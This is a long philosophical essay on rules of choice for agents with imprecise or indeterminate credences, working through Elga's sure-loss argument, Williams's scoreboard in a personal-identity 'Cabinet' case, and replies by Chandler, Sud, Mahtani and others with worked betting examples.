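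Alpha loses fifty dollars in the buyback, while someone who turns down both of Elga's bets only misses a gain. But whether she loses money or misses a gain depends on where she starts. Suppose she already holds both bets, which together guarantee her five dollars, and a friend offers to take each of them without paying. A permissive rule would allow her to give away Bet A and then Bet B, and she would lose five dollars, even though her opinions and the final outcomes are the same as when she turned the bets down. Missing a certain gain may feel less foolish than paying for nothing, but in both cases the agent could have done better on every sharpening, or whatever the weather.

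Permissive rules allow the loss without requiring it. The midpoint rule requires the woman with the three tickets to buy all three, so she is bound to lose twenty dollars if she follows it. An agent who follows a permissive rule, by contrast, can take one of Elga's bets whenever they are offered without breaking the rule. The strongest objection to such a rule is that it fails to forbid a bad series of choices, and a defender might reply that we can criticise the series by other standards. Randomize weakens that reply, because it requires Alpha to choose with specified probabilities. If he makes each choice independently, he cannot ensure in advance that he will both follow the rule and avoid the loss.

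### Missing evidence and missing facts

Elga's agent has every credence from 0.1 to 0.8, but Alpha's set contains only 0 and 1 for the claim that he survives. Either agent may turn down both offers, since that requires only a low credence and a high one, but the difference affects whether they have reason to accept both. For Elga's agent, taking both bets is the best course at any credence between 0.4 and 0.6, which her range includes. For Alpha, taking both deals is not the best course on any sharpening. On those where he survives, the investment alone would bring him 15 dollars instead of 5, and on the rest the loan alone would. Each deal is permissible by itself, but the only combination that guarantees him a profit is a compromise of the kind that Caprice forbids in a single choice. If the broker offered him the four combinations as a package, he would have to turn down the certain five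 dollars and take only one of the deals, even though its payoff depends on a question that has no answer. Anyone who found the ban on hedging hard to accept in the case of the doctor or the hamster will find it just as hard to accept here.

The gap in Alpha's set also makes his behaviour more erratic than that of Mahtani's bettor, who reliably accepts below 10 cents and reliably refuses above 80. If Alpha can pay for Omega to receive a dollar, then under Randomize he may accept or refuse at any price between zero and a dollar.

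The two arguments differ most in what they imply the agent should do about her beliefs. In Elga's example, there is a fact about whether it will rain. The agent lacks evidence about it now, but by tomorrow evening she will know which bet would have paid. Elga thinks she should have a precise credence, but he leaves open whether her evidence allows only one. She could settle on 0.3 or 0.5, and either would keep her from refusing both bets.

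Alpha cannot take this advice so easily. On Williams's account of belief, since Alpha knows all the physical facts, a credence of 0.5 that he will survive is wrong on every sharpening. A credence of 1 or 0 would be right on some sharpenings, but it would be a firm opinion about something that no fact settles. He could keep his set of beliefs and act as though the probability were 0.5, as the midpoint rule requires. He would then accept both the 10-dollar investment and the loan, and in the buyback he would not cancel after investing. But he would again be weighing one column against the other. He would invest whenever the prize was large enough, and a doctor who followed the same rule would give the cheap treatment to the borderline patient. This would remove the two most distinctive features of Williams's theory, inconstancy and the ban on compromise.

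Elga's objection to strict rules is thus at least as strong in the Cabinet as it was with the stranger's bag, and a rule that lets Alpha choose afresh each time exposes him to the buyback. Williams's solution is to let Alpha's earlier choices limit his later ones.

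## Can she avoid the loss by keeping later choices in line with earlier ones?

Alpha loses money in the buyback because he invests as if he will survive and then cancels as if he won't. He would be safe if he had to act on the same sharpening both times. Weatherson's own version of Caprice requires this, because it permits a series of choices only if the whole series is best on some one sharpening. Investing and then cancelling is not best on any sharpening, so the rule forbids it.

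Williams revises Randomize along the same lines. Alpha could pick a sharpening at random before the broker's first offer and stick with it. If he survives on half the sharpenings, he still has an even chance of investing. But his two choices are no longer independent, and once he has invested, he has zero chance of cancelling.

### Plans for every situation

A rule about whole series helps only someone who can choose a whole series. Alpha does not know which offers he will meet, so he would need a plan that covers all of them. Williams calls such a complete plan a hyperplan, and imagines a "hyperplanner" who works out what to do in every situation she might face before she does anything. If her hyperplan is best on some sharpening, she cannot suffer a sure loss, because that would require another course that is better on every sharpening, including that one.

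Williams does not object to this advice for hyperplanners, but thinks it is useless to anyone else. He says he can no more adopt a hyperplan than throw a dart twenty metres and hit the bullseye, and a theory that required him to do either would be irrelevant to him. He accepts other unrealistic assumptions in decision theory, for instance that agents can reason perfectly through very long chains of choices. Unlike the assumption that agents can adopt hyperplans, these only help to identify the best of the acts open to a real person, who may not be clever enough to find it herself.

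An ideal adviser also could not tell Alpha what to do next just by working out the right hyperplan. Investing is part of the excellent plan to invest and keep, but also of the dreadful plan to invest and cancel. Unless the adviser knows how Alpha will choose later, she should not tell him to invest.

The philosopher Michael Caie suggested to Williams that an agent could keep track of a hyperplan by adopting the exact beliefs and desires that justify it. Williams answers that we represent people with sets of credences partly because they do not seem able to keep track of exact ones. This answer is more convincing for someone who would have to settle hundreds of unrelated borderline questions in advance than for Alpha, who could cover every offer that depends on the Cabinet by remembering to act as if he will survive.

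### The scoreboard

Williams therefore looks for a rule that lets the agent commit herself a little at a time. He adapts a scoreboard from Stewart Shapiro's work on vague language. At the start, every sharpening is on the board. When the agent does something that is best on only some sharpenings, she crosses off the others. Her next act must be best on at least one sharpening still on the board. Williams calls such an act dynamically permissible.

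A choice about one machine can then limit a choice about another. In the earlier example, the acceptable thresholds for survival were 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the connection between Alpha and Omega had strength 0.65. If Alpha invests, he crosses off 0.7 and 0.8, since he does not survive on those. Suppose the operator then resets the dials to make the connection's strength 0.75, and the broker offers a new investment. Alpha survives on both remaining thresholds, so he must invest, although he could have refused if this had been his first choice.

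Randomize works in the same way, except that the agent recalculates the chances from the live sharpenings before each choice. Williams illustrates this with an agent who chooses between A and not-A, and then between B and not-B. Doing both A and B would be a sure loss, so no sharpening favours it. The other courses have the shares in the second column:

| Course | Share of sharpenings | Chance at first choice | Chance at second choice | Overall chance |
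|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A and not-B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Not-A and B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2/7 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.7 | 5/7 | 0.5 |

The sharpenings that favour A make up 0.3 of the total, so she does A with chance 0.3. All of them also favour not-B, so if she does A, she is certain to choose not-B. If she does not do A, the live sharpenings make up 0.7 of the original total. Those that favour B make up 0.2 of that total and those that favour not-B make up 0.5, so dividing by 0.7 gives chances of 2/7 and 5/7. Multiplying the chances in each row gives the original share of sharpenings that favour that course.

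The overall chance of B is also the same as before. By the law of total probability,

Ch(B) = Ch(A) × Ch(B given A) + Ch(not-A) × Ch(B given not-A) = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2

This is the share of sharpenings that favoured B at the outset. (Williams's text gives B and not-B overall chances of 0.5 each, but his figures yield 0.2 and 0.8.) If the agent had made the choices independently, with chances of 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, she would have suffered the sure loss 6 per cent of the time. The scoreboard removes that risk without changing how often she does A or B.

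In the buyback, Alpha invests with chance k, the degree to which it is determinate that he survives. By investing, he rules out every sharpening on which he is not Omega. Cancelling is best only on the sharpenings he has ruled out, so he must keep the investment. His chance of a sure loss therefore falls from k(1 − k) to zero.

The scoreboard also keeps Alpha from refusing both the investment and the loan that reproduce Elga's bets. If he refuses the investment, the only sharpenings left are ones on which he does not survive, and on those he should take the loan. If he accepts the investment, he must refuse the loan. He therefore always takes exactly one of the deals. This prevents the sure loss, but he can never take both deals, which would guarantee him five dollars, and the ban on compromise remains.

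Williams assumes throughout that if each act in a finite series is a good choice, the series should be good too. The statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld disagrees. He kept a controversial principle of choice under uncertainty even though it leads agents to make series of choices that are worse than others open to them. Williams replies that it is still useful to know which rules for single choices would produce good series, whether or not rationality requires anyone to follow them.

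### Do people keep a scoreboard?

Williams finds some support in a puzzle called the forced march. Someone looks at a row of colour patches that runs from red to orange in steps too small to see, and has to say whether each patch is red. Once she has called one patch red, she feels strong pressure to call the next one red too, even if she would probably have called it "not red" had she seen it first.

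Suppose there are 99 borderline patches and 100 equally weighted places to draw the line. She calls the first patch red with chance 99/100. If she does, she crosses off the one line that would make it not red, then calls the next patch red with chance 98/99, and so on. If she calls the first 90 patches red, ten lines are left, and she will call the rather orange 91st patch red with chance 9/10. Had she started with that patch, the chance would have been only 9/100. These figures are consistent, because she has a one-in-ten chance of calling all of the first 90 patches red, and a tenth of 9/10 is 9/100.

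Williams's model captures the pressure to go on saying "red", even though he designed it to solve a different problem. But he admits that it may not fit what people do next. Once they have said "not red", they tend to go back and say the same of the last few patches they had called red. Someone who kept a scoreboard would not do this. People evidently feel some pressure to be consistent with what they have just said, but they also revise it. A person who treated her investments this way might well accept the buyback.

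### Narrow, Plan and Sequence

Four years earlier, Elga had considered three rules like these for imprecise credences, among the global rules that he rejected.

Under the rule called Narrow, an agent's beliefs become more precise when she acts. For example, someone whose credence in rain runs from 10 to 80 per cent might refuse Bet A, which pays out if it stays dry. She then discards every credence on which refusing was a mistake, which leaves 60 to 80 per cent. Bet B is clearly worth taking at those credences, so she accepts it.

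Elga objects that this requires her to change her mind without any relevant evidence. Suppose her credence in rain is so imprecise that she may wear either an uncomfortable rain-poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. According to Narrow, she becomes confident of rain if she puts on the poncho, and confident that it will stay dry if she puts on the jacket. But she has learned only what she is wearing, and she knows that her clothes don't affect the weather and that she has no special sense for rain guiding her choice. The usual rule for sets of credences, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to update each probability function on what one has learned. If every function treats her clothes as irrelevant to the weather, her credence in rain does not change.

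Under Plan, her beliefs don't change. When she refuses Bet A, she also plans to accept Bet B, and she does so unless something unforeseen happens. Elga credits the idea to Tom Dougherty, who described it without endorsing it. Sequence, which Elga adapts from Weatherson and Caspar Hare, requires neither a change in her beliefs nor a plan. Under Sequence, each refusal is rational, but refusing one bet after the other is irrational.

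Elga uses the same example against both. Sally has a very imprecise credence in rain and cares only about money. In one situation, she refuses Bet A and then receives an offer of Bet B. In the other, she receives only the offer of Bet B. Her beliefs about the weather are the same in both, and so are the amounts she can win or lose from now on. Elga concludes that rationality must demand the same of her in both situations. Yet according to Plan and Sequence, she can refuse Bet B and remain perfectly rational only if she has not already refused Bet A. (The published paper gets the two situations the wrong way round in its discussion of Sequence, which Elga corrects in his errata.)

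One might reply that the situations differ because Sally would be breaking a plan in one of them. Elga asks whether she minds breaking plans. If it made her feel guilty, or if reconsidering took effort, she would have a reason to stick to her plan, but then she would care about something besides money. If she does not mind, Elga finds it mysterious why the plan should count. A bare rule against breaking plans seems to him no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors that applies even if she does not mind broken mirrors.

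The principle behind this argument is Separability, which requires us to judge a choice only by what can still happen, not by earlier choices. The scoreboard violates it. Imagine a man who is just like Alpha except that he lost $100 in the street and then received the same investment contract as a gift. The broker offers each of them $50 to cancel. They now face the same possible outcomes and have the same beliefs and desires. Yet only the other man may cancel, because he has not made a choice yet and still has all his sharpenings, while Alpha has crossed off those on which he does not survive.

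### Must the past be irrelevant?

Williams's first reply to Elga, which concerns Narrow, is that the scoreboard need not be a state of belief. Alpha's beliefs can stay the same, with every sharpening still represented, while he uses the scoreboard as a separate record of which sharpenings he may act on. Its only use is to help him complete a series of acts that his unchanged beliefs permit. Williams sees nothing wrong with updating it without evidence, since it does not represent Alpha's opinion about anything.

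This deals with the poncho case, but it makes the rule more like Plan and so exposes it to the case of Sally. Alpha wants money and a long life, not a consistent record of choices, and Elga could ask why he should care about that record any more than about a mirror.

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier offer an answer in their theories of resolute choice. They hold that a rational agent must sometimes carry out her plan even when this does not particularly serve her desires at the time, because people who keep their plans satisfy their desires better than people who do not. Elga sides with Michael Bratman, who adapted an objection that J. J. C. Smart had made to rule utilitarianism, the view that we should follow the rules that do most good. Smart called it "rule worship" to follow a rule we value for the good it does when breaking it would do more. Bratman objects in the same way to keeping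 a plan when breaking it would better satisfy our desires. McClennen and Laura DeHelian have defended resolute choice against Bratman, and the dispute continues.

Resolute choice is easier to defend in the Cabinet than in the cases that made it controversial. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay someone a fortune if, at midnight, she intends to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day. By the time she has to drink it, she has either won the money or not, so drinking can only make her feel ill. To be resolute, she must act against everything she now wants. Alpha can be resolute without doing that, because keeping the investment gives up a gain of 5 on the sharpenings where he is not Omega but avoids a loss of 95 on the others. His desires do not settle what he should do, so he needs some other way of choosing, and sticking to what he did before is at least as sensible as picking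 at random. Elga's comparison with mirrors does not undermine this, since even a superstition about mirrors would be a harmless way to break ties.

But this shows only that Alpha may stick to his earlier choice, and Williams needs to show that he must. Otherwise Alpha could break the tie the other way and take the fifty dollars.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, tries to forbid the sure loss without giving up Separability. He suggests that it is vague which precise credence Sally has, and therefore vague what rationality requires of her. Suppose she has refused Bet A. On the credences above 0.6, she was right to refuse it and must now accept Bet B. On those below 0.4, she was wrong to refuse it and would be wrong to accept Bet B. So it is indeterminate whether she must accept Bet B, but whatever rationality requires of her is the same as if she had never been offered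 Bet A. If she refuses both bets, it is determinate that she has acted irrationally at least once, but indeterminate when.

The same account would apply to Alpha. If he invests and then cancels, one of these acts was certainly irrational, but it is indeterminate which. This neatly explains what is wrong with the series but, like Rinard's rule, it does not help him decide what to do next. He can see that cancelling would make it certain that he has been irrational, but if investing was the mistake, keeping the investment would make it worse. The account could guide him only if he cared about his whole record of choices, and Elga would again ask why he should. Roberts accepts that it can be indeterminate what rationality requires.

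Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2014), in *Should Subjective Probabilities be Sharp?*, reject Elga's assumption that an agent must avoid every series of choices that is worse than another she could have made. They argue that she should make the best decision she can at the time, and that a standard for judging the series afterwards does not help her do so. They also argue that an earlier bet can properly affect a later one. If Sally has accepted Bet A, for example, adding Bet B guarantees her five dollars, whereas Bet B on its own is a gamble. This is true, but it does not answer Elga's example, in which she has refused Bet A and so holds no bets, exactly as if the bookmaker had offered her only Bet B. The argument that a series can only be judged afterwards also does little to help Alpha, because he could see the loss coming before he signed the second contract.

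### How long should a choice bind?

A permanent scoreboard would make Alpha rigid. Mahtani describes a bettor who is offered two tickets, one for 50 cents and one for 51, each worth a dollar if it rains. She buys both on a whim. Five minutes later the bookmaker cancels the bets because the betting slips have blown away, and makes the same offers again. Mahtani thinks that someone with an imprecise credence might now refuse both. Narrow forbids this, because buying both tickets the first time would have eliminated all her credences below 0.51.

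Mahtani sees more hope for Plan and Sequence, because their defenders can limit them to certain series. Perhaps a series counts only if the agent sees its parts as one larger act, or only if it is the kind of thing she ought to plan for. Elga's two bets would then count, but the blown-away slips would not. Williams could limit the scoreboard in the same way, but he does not say when a record should begin or end. If Alpha clears the board between investing and cancelling, he can lose his money again. If he never clears it, he will answer every later question about surviving the Cabinet as he answered the first. Williams accepts that Alpha's behaviour will become constant, but says that testing duplicates of Alpha, or wiping his memory between trials, would still reveal his inconstancy.

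People whose credences are imprecise because they lack evidence face another problem. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, considers an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". In both cases they choose the bet whose chances they know. No single probability function fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Bradley shows that several rules that avoid Elga's sure loss also forbid this pattern when the choices are made in sequence.

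The scoreboard would forbid it too. Someone who bets on red crosses off every function on which blue is more likely, and on all the rest "not blue" is at least as good a bet as "not red". The two are equally good if blue and red are equally likely, but Bradley notes that a slightly larger prize for blue would change this. He thinks this is a serious defect, because such preferences are among the main reasons for believing in imprecise credences. The defect matters less to Williams, who represents Alpha with a set because there is no fact about whether Alpha survives, not because Alpha prefers known chances.

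### Changing one's mind when there is no fact

Williams's second reply to Elga is to accept Narrow for indeterminate questions, so that when Alpha invests, he comes to believe that he will survive. This is the basis of mind-making. It has a clear advantage over a mere record, because Elga's argument about Sally assumes that her beliefs are the same in both situations. If Alpha has changed his mind and the man with the gift has not, their beliefs differ, and Separability allows them to choose differently.

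The remaining difficulty, the poncho, seems to me much less serious in the Cabinet. The woman in the poncho has become confident about something that the weather will settle, so she may turn out to be wrong, and in the meantime she may cancel a picnic for no good reason. Alpha cannot be wrong in this way, because crossing off a sharpening doesn't change any of his credences about the physical facts, including where every particle of Omega's body will be. It changes his opinion only about a question that those facts leave open.

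Still, a person can have evidence that a question has no answer. Alpha knows that it is indeterminate whether he is Omega, and this seems a good reason not to form a firm belief either way. If a duplicate of Alpha with the same evidence rejected the investment, he would come to believe that he will not survive. Neither could give the other a reason to change his mind, and each would have to admit that he could as easily have ended up with the opposite belief. Elga's complaint that the change has no basis in evidence therefore still applies, but it has less force than in the case of rain, where the change also risked error.

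Both ways of coordinating Alpha's choices thus require him to accept something odd, either a record that binds him for no reason he cares about or a belief he knows is arbitrary. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argues that Elga has not shown that agents with imprecise credences need either. Elga valued each bet without considering what the agent would do about the other, and under some rules of choice an agent who looks ahead should choose differently.

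## Can she avoid the loss by foreseeing what she will choose?

An agent who knows which offers are coming can try to predict her later choices and allow for them now. The usual method is backward induction. She starts with the last choice she might face and works out what she would do there, for each way she might have arrived. Then she goes back one step, values each act by where it would lead, and repeats this until she reaches the present. Huntley and Troffaes point out that this is far more efficient than comparing every complete plan, because larger problems have an enormous number of plans. If her probabilities are all precise and nonzero, the two methods give the same result.

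Backward induction might therefore give Alpha the benefits of a hyperplan without his adopting one. It also respects Separability, since he looks only at what can still happen. But he has to be able to predict his later choices, and whether he can depends on his rule of choice.

### A pessimist takes both bets

Suppose an agent values each act at the lowest expected value that any credence in her range gives it, and picks the act whose lowest value is highest. Her credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8. If either of Elga's two bets came alone, she would refuse it, because on some credences in her range she should expect to lose money. It is tempting to conclude that she will refuse both. But by the time she considers Bet B, she knows what she did about Bet A, and this changes the sums:

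| | Worst case if she accepts B | Worst case if she refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| She has accepted A | 5 | 15 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.8 = −5 |
| She has refused A | 15 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.9 = −7.50 | 0 |

She will accept Bet B if she has accepted Bet A and refuse it if she has refused Bet A. Her first choice is therefore between taking both bets, which guarantees her five dollars, and taking neither, which gives her nothing. So she accepts Bet A, and then Bet B.

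Chandler, Bradley and Steele, and Sahlin and Weirich (in *Unsharp sharpness*) all defended the worst-case rule in this way. Seidenfeld pressed closely related points on Elga in a long email correspondence. Elga had written in a footnote that a rule of this kind often lets an agent refuse both bets, but in his errata he withdrew the claim and accepted that the rule escapes his criticisms. The rule also gives the right result for Sally. If she has refused Bet A, she refuses Bet B, just as she would if the bookmaker had offered her nothing else.

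The result does not depend on the range from 0.1 to 0.8. Chandler shows that if the agent's lowest credence in rain is above 0.4, she will accept Bet B even after refusing Bet A. If it is 0.4 or lower, refusing Bet A has a worst case no better than 0, while accepting it has a worst case of at least 5, so she accepts Bet A. The proof assumes that she knows her own credences, is sure that they will not change and that she will choose rationally, and remembers her first choice and expects to remember it. Elga's principle omits most of these conditions. Chandler replies that Elga gave no reason to hold an agent to the principle when she lacks such knowledge of herself.

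Elga still sees a drawback in the worst-case rule, because it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, as he credits Seidenfeld with showing first. For example, suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of the pessimist's sight and offers her a bet that wins 10 dollars on heads and loses 5 on tails. The coin has nothing to do with the weather, so the bet is worth 2.50 dollars to her on every credence in her range. A friend who has seen the coin and a perfect forecast now offers to tell her whether they "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and it will rain, or it landed tails and it will stay dry.

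If they match, her credence in heads becomes her earlier credence in rain, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and the bet's worst-case expected value is −3.50. If they do not match, her credence in heads ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, and the worst-case expected value is −2. She would refuse the bet either way. Since she can foresee this, she should be willing to pay up to 2.50 to keep her friend quiet.

She would not necessarily avoid this by giving up pessimism. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ordinary expected-utility maximizer never has reason to turn down free evidence. Bradley and Steele show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2015) that his theorem does not extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing rules of choice.

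A pessimistic Alpha can use the same method in the Cabinet. He takes both the loan and the investment, since each protects him against the other, and gets his certain five dollars. In the buyback, he sees that he would cancel after investing, because the worst case is −95 if he cancels and −100 if he keeps the contract. Investing therefore has a worst case of −95, while rejecting the offer has a worst case of −90, so he rejects it. He avoids both sure losses, but he remains the pessimist who never invests, which is one of the patterns Williams wanted to exclude.

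### When the rule leaves the later choice open

Backward induction helps an agent much less if she follows Caprice. She may accept or refuse Bet B whether she accepted or refused Bet A, so she can know her beliefs, desires and rule perfectly and still not know what she will do.

Chandler proves that permissive rules fail even with all his extra assumptions in place. His proof uses an agent whose set, like Alpha's, contains only the credences 0 and 1. Suppose the lender makes his offer first and Alpha thinks himself equally likely to accept or refuse the investment later. On the sharpenings where he is Omega, the values are:

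Refuse the loan: 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 0 = 7.50

Take the loan: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2.50

Refusing is best on these sharpenings, so Caprice permits it. When Alpha is offered the investment, Caprice permits him to refuse that too. (Chandler does the calculation for a credence of 0, on which refusing is worse, but a credence of 1 gives the result he needs.) Alpha may therefore end up with neither deal, even though he has looked ahead as carefully as he can.

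### Forward Looking

An agent who cannot predict her later choice may still know which choices her rule would permit. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, builds a rule on this. Under Forward Looking, an act must pass two tests:

1. It belongs to some series of acts, starting now, that is best on at least one credence in the agent's set.
2. It is not "sequence-dominated". An act is sequence-dominated if permissible later choices could turn it into a series that is best on no credence, while some other act available now carries no such risk.

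Elga's bets illustrate this when the agent's credences range from 0.1 to 0.8. If she refuses Bet A, she may later refuse Bet B, and refusing both is not best on any credence. If she accepts Bet A, she will end up with either Bet A alone or both bets, and each of these is best on some credence in her range. So she must accept Bet A, and may then accept or refuse Bet B.

For a single choice, the rule is the same as Caprice, and for an agent with precise credences it amounts to maximizing expected utility. It also respects Separability. If Sally has refused Bet A, perhaps by mistake, the rule leaves her as free to refuse Bet B as if the bookmaker had never offered her Bet A. Sud compares the second test, which may look like a patch designed for Elga's example, to a familiar principle of game theory, with the agent's later self as the other player. The principle is that a player should not choose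 a strategy if another does at least as well whatever the other players do, and sometimes better.

Sud proves that the rule always works for a finite series of two-way choices between bets on a single claim, if the agent knows what is coming and her credence covers an interval. The proof shows that the last offer she could permissibly decide either way constrains her earlier choices. Each of them must be best at the credence at which that offer's two options are equally good. If Bet A comes first, the relevant credence is 0.4, where Bet B breaks even and Bet A is worth five dollars, so she must accept Bet A. If Bet B comes first, the relevant credence is 0.6, and she must accept Bet B instead. Sud reports that some people object to this dependence on order, but he does not share their worry.

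The amounts at stake matter in the same way. If Bet B still comes second but wins only 5 dollars instead of 15, it breaks even when the probability of rain is two thirds. At that probability, Bet A has an expected value of about −1.67 dollars, so the agent must refuse it, although neither Bet A nor her opinion about rain has changed. A precise agent would need some reason to treat rain as two-thirds likely, but under Forward Looking that number comes from the bookmaker's terms.

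### Forward Looking in the buyback

Sud does not discuss survival, but the buyback is a useful illustration. Suppose Alpha knows from the start that the broker will offer to return 50 dollars of his 100. If he invests, he may then cancel, and that series of choices is best on no sharpening. Rejecting the investment is best on the sharpenings where he is not Omega, and it leaves him no further choices. Investing is therefore sequence-dominated, and Alpha must reject it.

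This prevents the sure loss, but the reason is unrelated to whether Alpha is Omega. If the broker had never planned a buyback, Alpha could have invested. He could also have invested if the broker had promised to return the full 100 dollars, because cancelling would then leave him exactly where rejecting would. Merely having the option to cancel for 50 dollars means that he must reject the investment, however rich it would make Omega, even though he need never cancel.

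The rule also protects Alpha only from offers he expects. If the broker unexpectedly offers the buyback after Alpha has invested, Forward Looking permits him to cancel, whereas the scoreboard would forbid it. Sud thinks that an agent who refuses Elga's two bets without knowing that the second was coming has done nothing irrational, because she lacked information. This excuses Alpha's decision to invest, but it is a weaker excuse for cancelling, since by then he knows enough to see that he will lose money.

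The loan and the investment raise a further difficulty, because Alpha's set does not cover an interval and taking both deals is not best on any sharpening. If he takes the loan, he may then take the investment, and if he refuses the loan, he may then refuse the investment. Both series fail the first test. Since neither first step is safe, neither is sequence-dominated, so Forward Looking lets him refuse both deals. It therefore fails to protect him in a copy of the example that Sud designed it for.

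One could repair the rule by having Alpha avoid only series that are worse than another on every sharpening. Taking both deals would then be acceptable, and he would have to take the loan. But this gives up the ban on compromise for series of choices, and it would be odd to keep the ban only for single choices.

### Three doors

Even for credences that cover an interval, Forward Looking has limits, and Sud ends by strengthening Elga's argument. In his example, a game-show contestant picks one of Doors 1 to 3 and then one of Doors 4 to 6. The prizes depend on a claim about which he has every credence from 0 to 1. The table gives his total winnings in dollars, first if the claim is true and then if it is false:

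| | Door 4 | Door 5 | Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13 or 1 | 5 or 9 | 11 or 7 |
| Door 2 | 9 or 6 | 1 or 14 | 7 or 12 |
| Door 3 | 12 or 3 | 4 or 11 | 10 or 9 |

Whether the claim is true or false, Doors 1 and 5 together are worse than Doors 2 and 6, Doors 3 and 5 are worse than Doors 2 and 6, and Doors 2 and 4 are worse than Doors 1 and 6. Doors 4, 5 and 6 are each best on some credence (Door 4 if he is sure the claim is true, Door 5 if he is sure it is false, Door 6 at even odds), so he may pick any of them second. Whichever door he opens first, he may therefore end up with a pair that is certain to leave him worse off than another pair would.

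Sud also describes a case, which he credits to Seamus Bradley, where trouble arises with just two options at each step. The agent has two bets, each better than the other on some of her credences. She must first add a small bonus to one of them, and then choose one bet to keep. Whichever she improves, she may keep the other, and so miss a bonus she could have had on the bet she keeps. A broker could do this to Alpha with a party ticket and a contract that pays Omega. Sud concludes that Forward Looking answers Elga's original argument but not these harder versions, though avoiding sequence-dominated acts might still be one requirement of rationality among others.

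Sud considers another objection that bears on survival. Annie cares only about her own money. Her twin Anjali has the same beliefs and cares only about Annie's money. Annie decides about Bet A, then Anjali decides about Bet B on Annie's behalf. The financial stakes are the same as if Annie made both decisions, but Forward Looking now lets her refuse Bet A, because the second choice is not hers. Sud accepts this and suggests that facts about personal identity can matter to what rationality requires. The problem does not arise in the buyback, because Alpha makes both choices before he enters the Cabinet. But if Omega made the second choice, it would be indeterminate whether that choice was Alpha's own, and therefore whether the rule applied to him.

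### Choosing on a whim

Mahtani objects to every defence that relies on an agent's predictions of her own choices. She compares betting on an imprecise credence to being asked whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets, with the jar as the prize for a correct answer. Most people would have no idea but would answer anyway. They might toss a coin or follow a feeling, and could easily have given the other answer. Neither they nor an onlooker with the same evidence could have predicted their answer.

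Bet B is such a case. For someone who has refused Bet A, it amounts to paying 40 cents for each dollar she would receive if it rains, and 0.4 lies well inside her range. She will typically decide on a whim, so she cannot work out beforehand what she will do. Anyone who follows the worst-case rule can work it out, as the pessimist did, but Mahtani answers that people with imprecise credences do not behave so regularly. She allows that the rule might be a rough model of how people choose, but backward induction works only if the agent follows the rule exactly and knows that she does.

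Mahtani does not think that precise credences solve the problem either. If people can have precise credences and still waver, precision does not explain why no sensible person would refuse both bets. If precision rules out wavering, then everyone who wavers is irrational, even by ordinary standards. She thinks the real task is to explain why people who usually waver become consistent when they face Elga's two bets. She allows that Plan or Sequence could explain this, if their defenders can answer Elga's objections.

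Her argument does little harm to Forward Looking, which needs to know only what the agent may do later. It applies with full force to an agent who follows Randomize, because he is unpredictable by design. Yet he has one advantage over Mahtani's bettor, since he knows the chances. Suppose Alpha's survival has degree of determinacy k and he makes each choice afresh, without a scoreboard. He knows that if he invests, he will keep the contract with chance k and cancel with chance 1 − k. Investing is then worth:

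If Alpha is Omega: 100k + 5(1 − k) = 5 + 95k

If Alpha is not Omega: −100k − 95(1 − k) = −95 − 5k

Rejecting is worth 10 and −90. If k is below one nineteenth, rejecting is better on every sharpening, and he avoids the loss by foreseeing his later choice. If k is higher, investing is still best on the sharpenings where he is Omega. He therefore invests with chance k, and his chance of investing and then cancelling is still k(1 − k), the same as without foresight. A scoreboard would make his later choice predictable, but it would prevent the loss even if he did not look ahead.

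### The dispute in 2026

In July 2026, Vasco Grilo, who agrees with Elga that credences should be precise, posted a summary of Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. Michael St Jules replied with an argument close to Sud's, that he should accept Bet A because he might otherwise end up refusing both bets. Grilo objected that imprecise probabilities are supposed to leave Bet A optional. St Jules answered that Bet A needs to be optional only when it is offered alone. This seems a fair answer, because Elga himself asked for no more freedom than that. St Jules's version also rules out only series that are worse than another in every case, so it would protect Alpha in the example of the loan and the investment.

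Another commenter, Evan LaForge, thought the puzzle arose from treating the bets as separate decisions. An agent who knows that both are coming has four options, and she can rule out "neither". A commenter called simon made a similar suggestion, then replied to it with an analysis, written with the AI model Claude, of a theorem that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. Roughly, Hammond showed that an agent must maximize expected utility if she treats a series of choices as equivalent to a single choice among plans, carries out the plan she chose, and respects Separability. Anyone who adopts LaForge's solution and wants to keep imprecise credences must therefore give up Separability.

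Sud keeps Separability but denies that a series of choices is equivalent to a single choice among plans. If a bookmaker offered all four combinations at once, his agent could choose Bet B alone, but when the bets come one at a time, she must start by accepting Bet A. Alpha is in the same position with the buyback. He could sign a contract that he could not cancel, but he may not sign a cancellable one with the intention of keeping it.

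## Should she accept payment to postpone the decision?

Elga raised a second problem in comments on an early version of Williams's paper. The broker again offers Alpha the investment, but Alpha can now also take a few extra dollars to postpone the decision for five minutes, when he will have to invest or reject. Williams assumes that the dollars add 1 to Alpha's utility, whether or not Alpha is Omega.

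Waiting looks like free money, since Alpha can still do whatever he would have done now. But he knows that he follows Randomize. If he survives on half the sharpenings, he has an even chance of investing in five minutes and an even chance of rejecting, so waiting is worth:

If Alpha is Omega: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = +56

If Alpha is not Omega: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
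|---|---|---|
| Invest now | +100 | −100 |
| Reject now | +10 | −90 |
| Wait | +56 | −94 |

Caprice forbids waiting because it comes second in both columns, like the cheap treatment for the borderline patient. The scoreboard does not change this, because this is Alpha's first choice and no sharpening has been ruled out yet.

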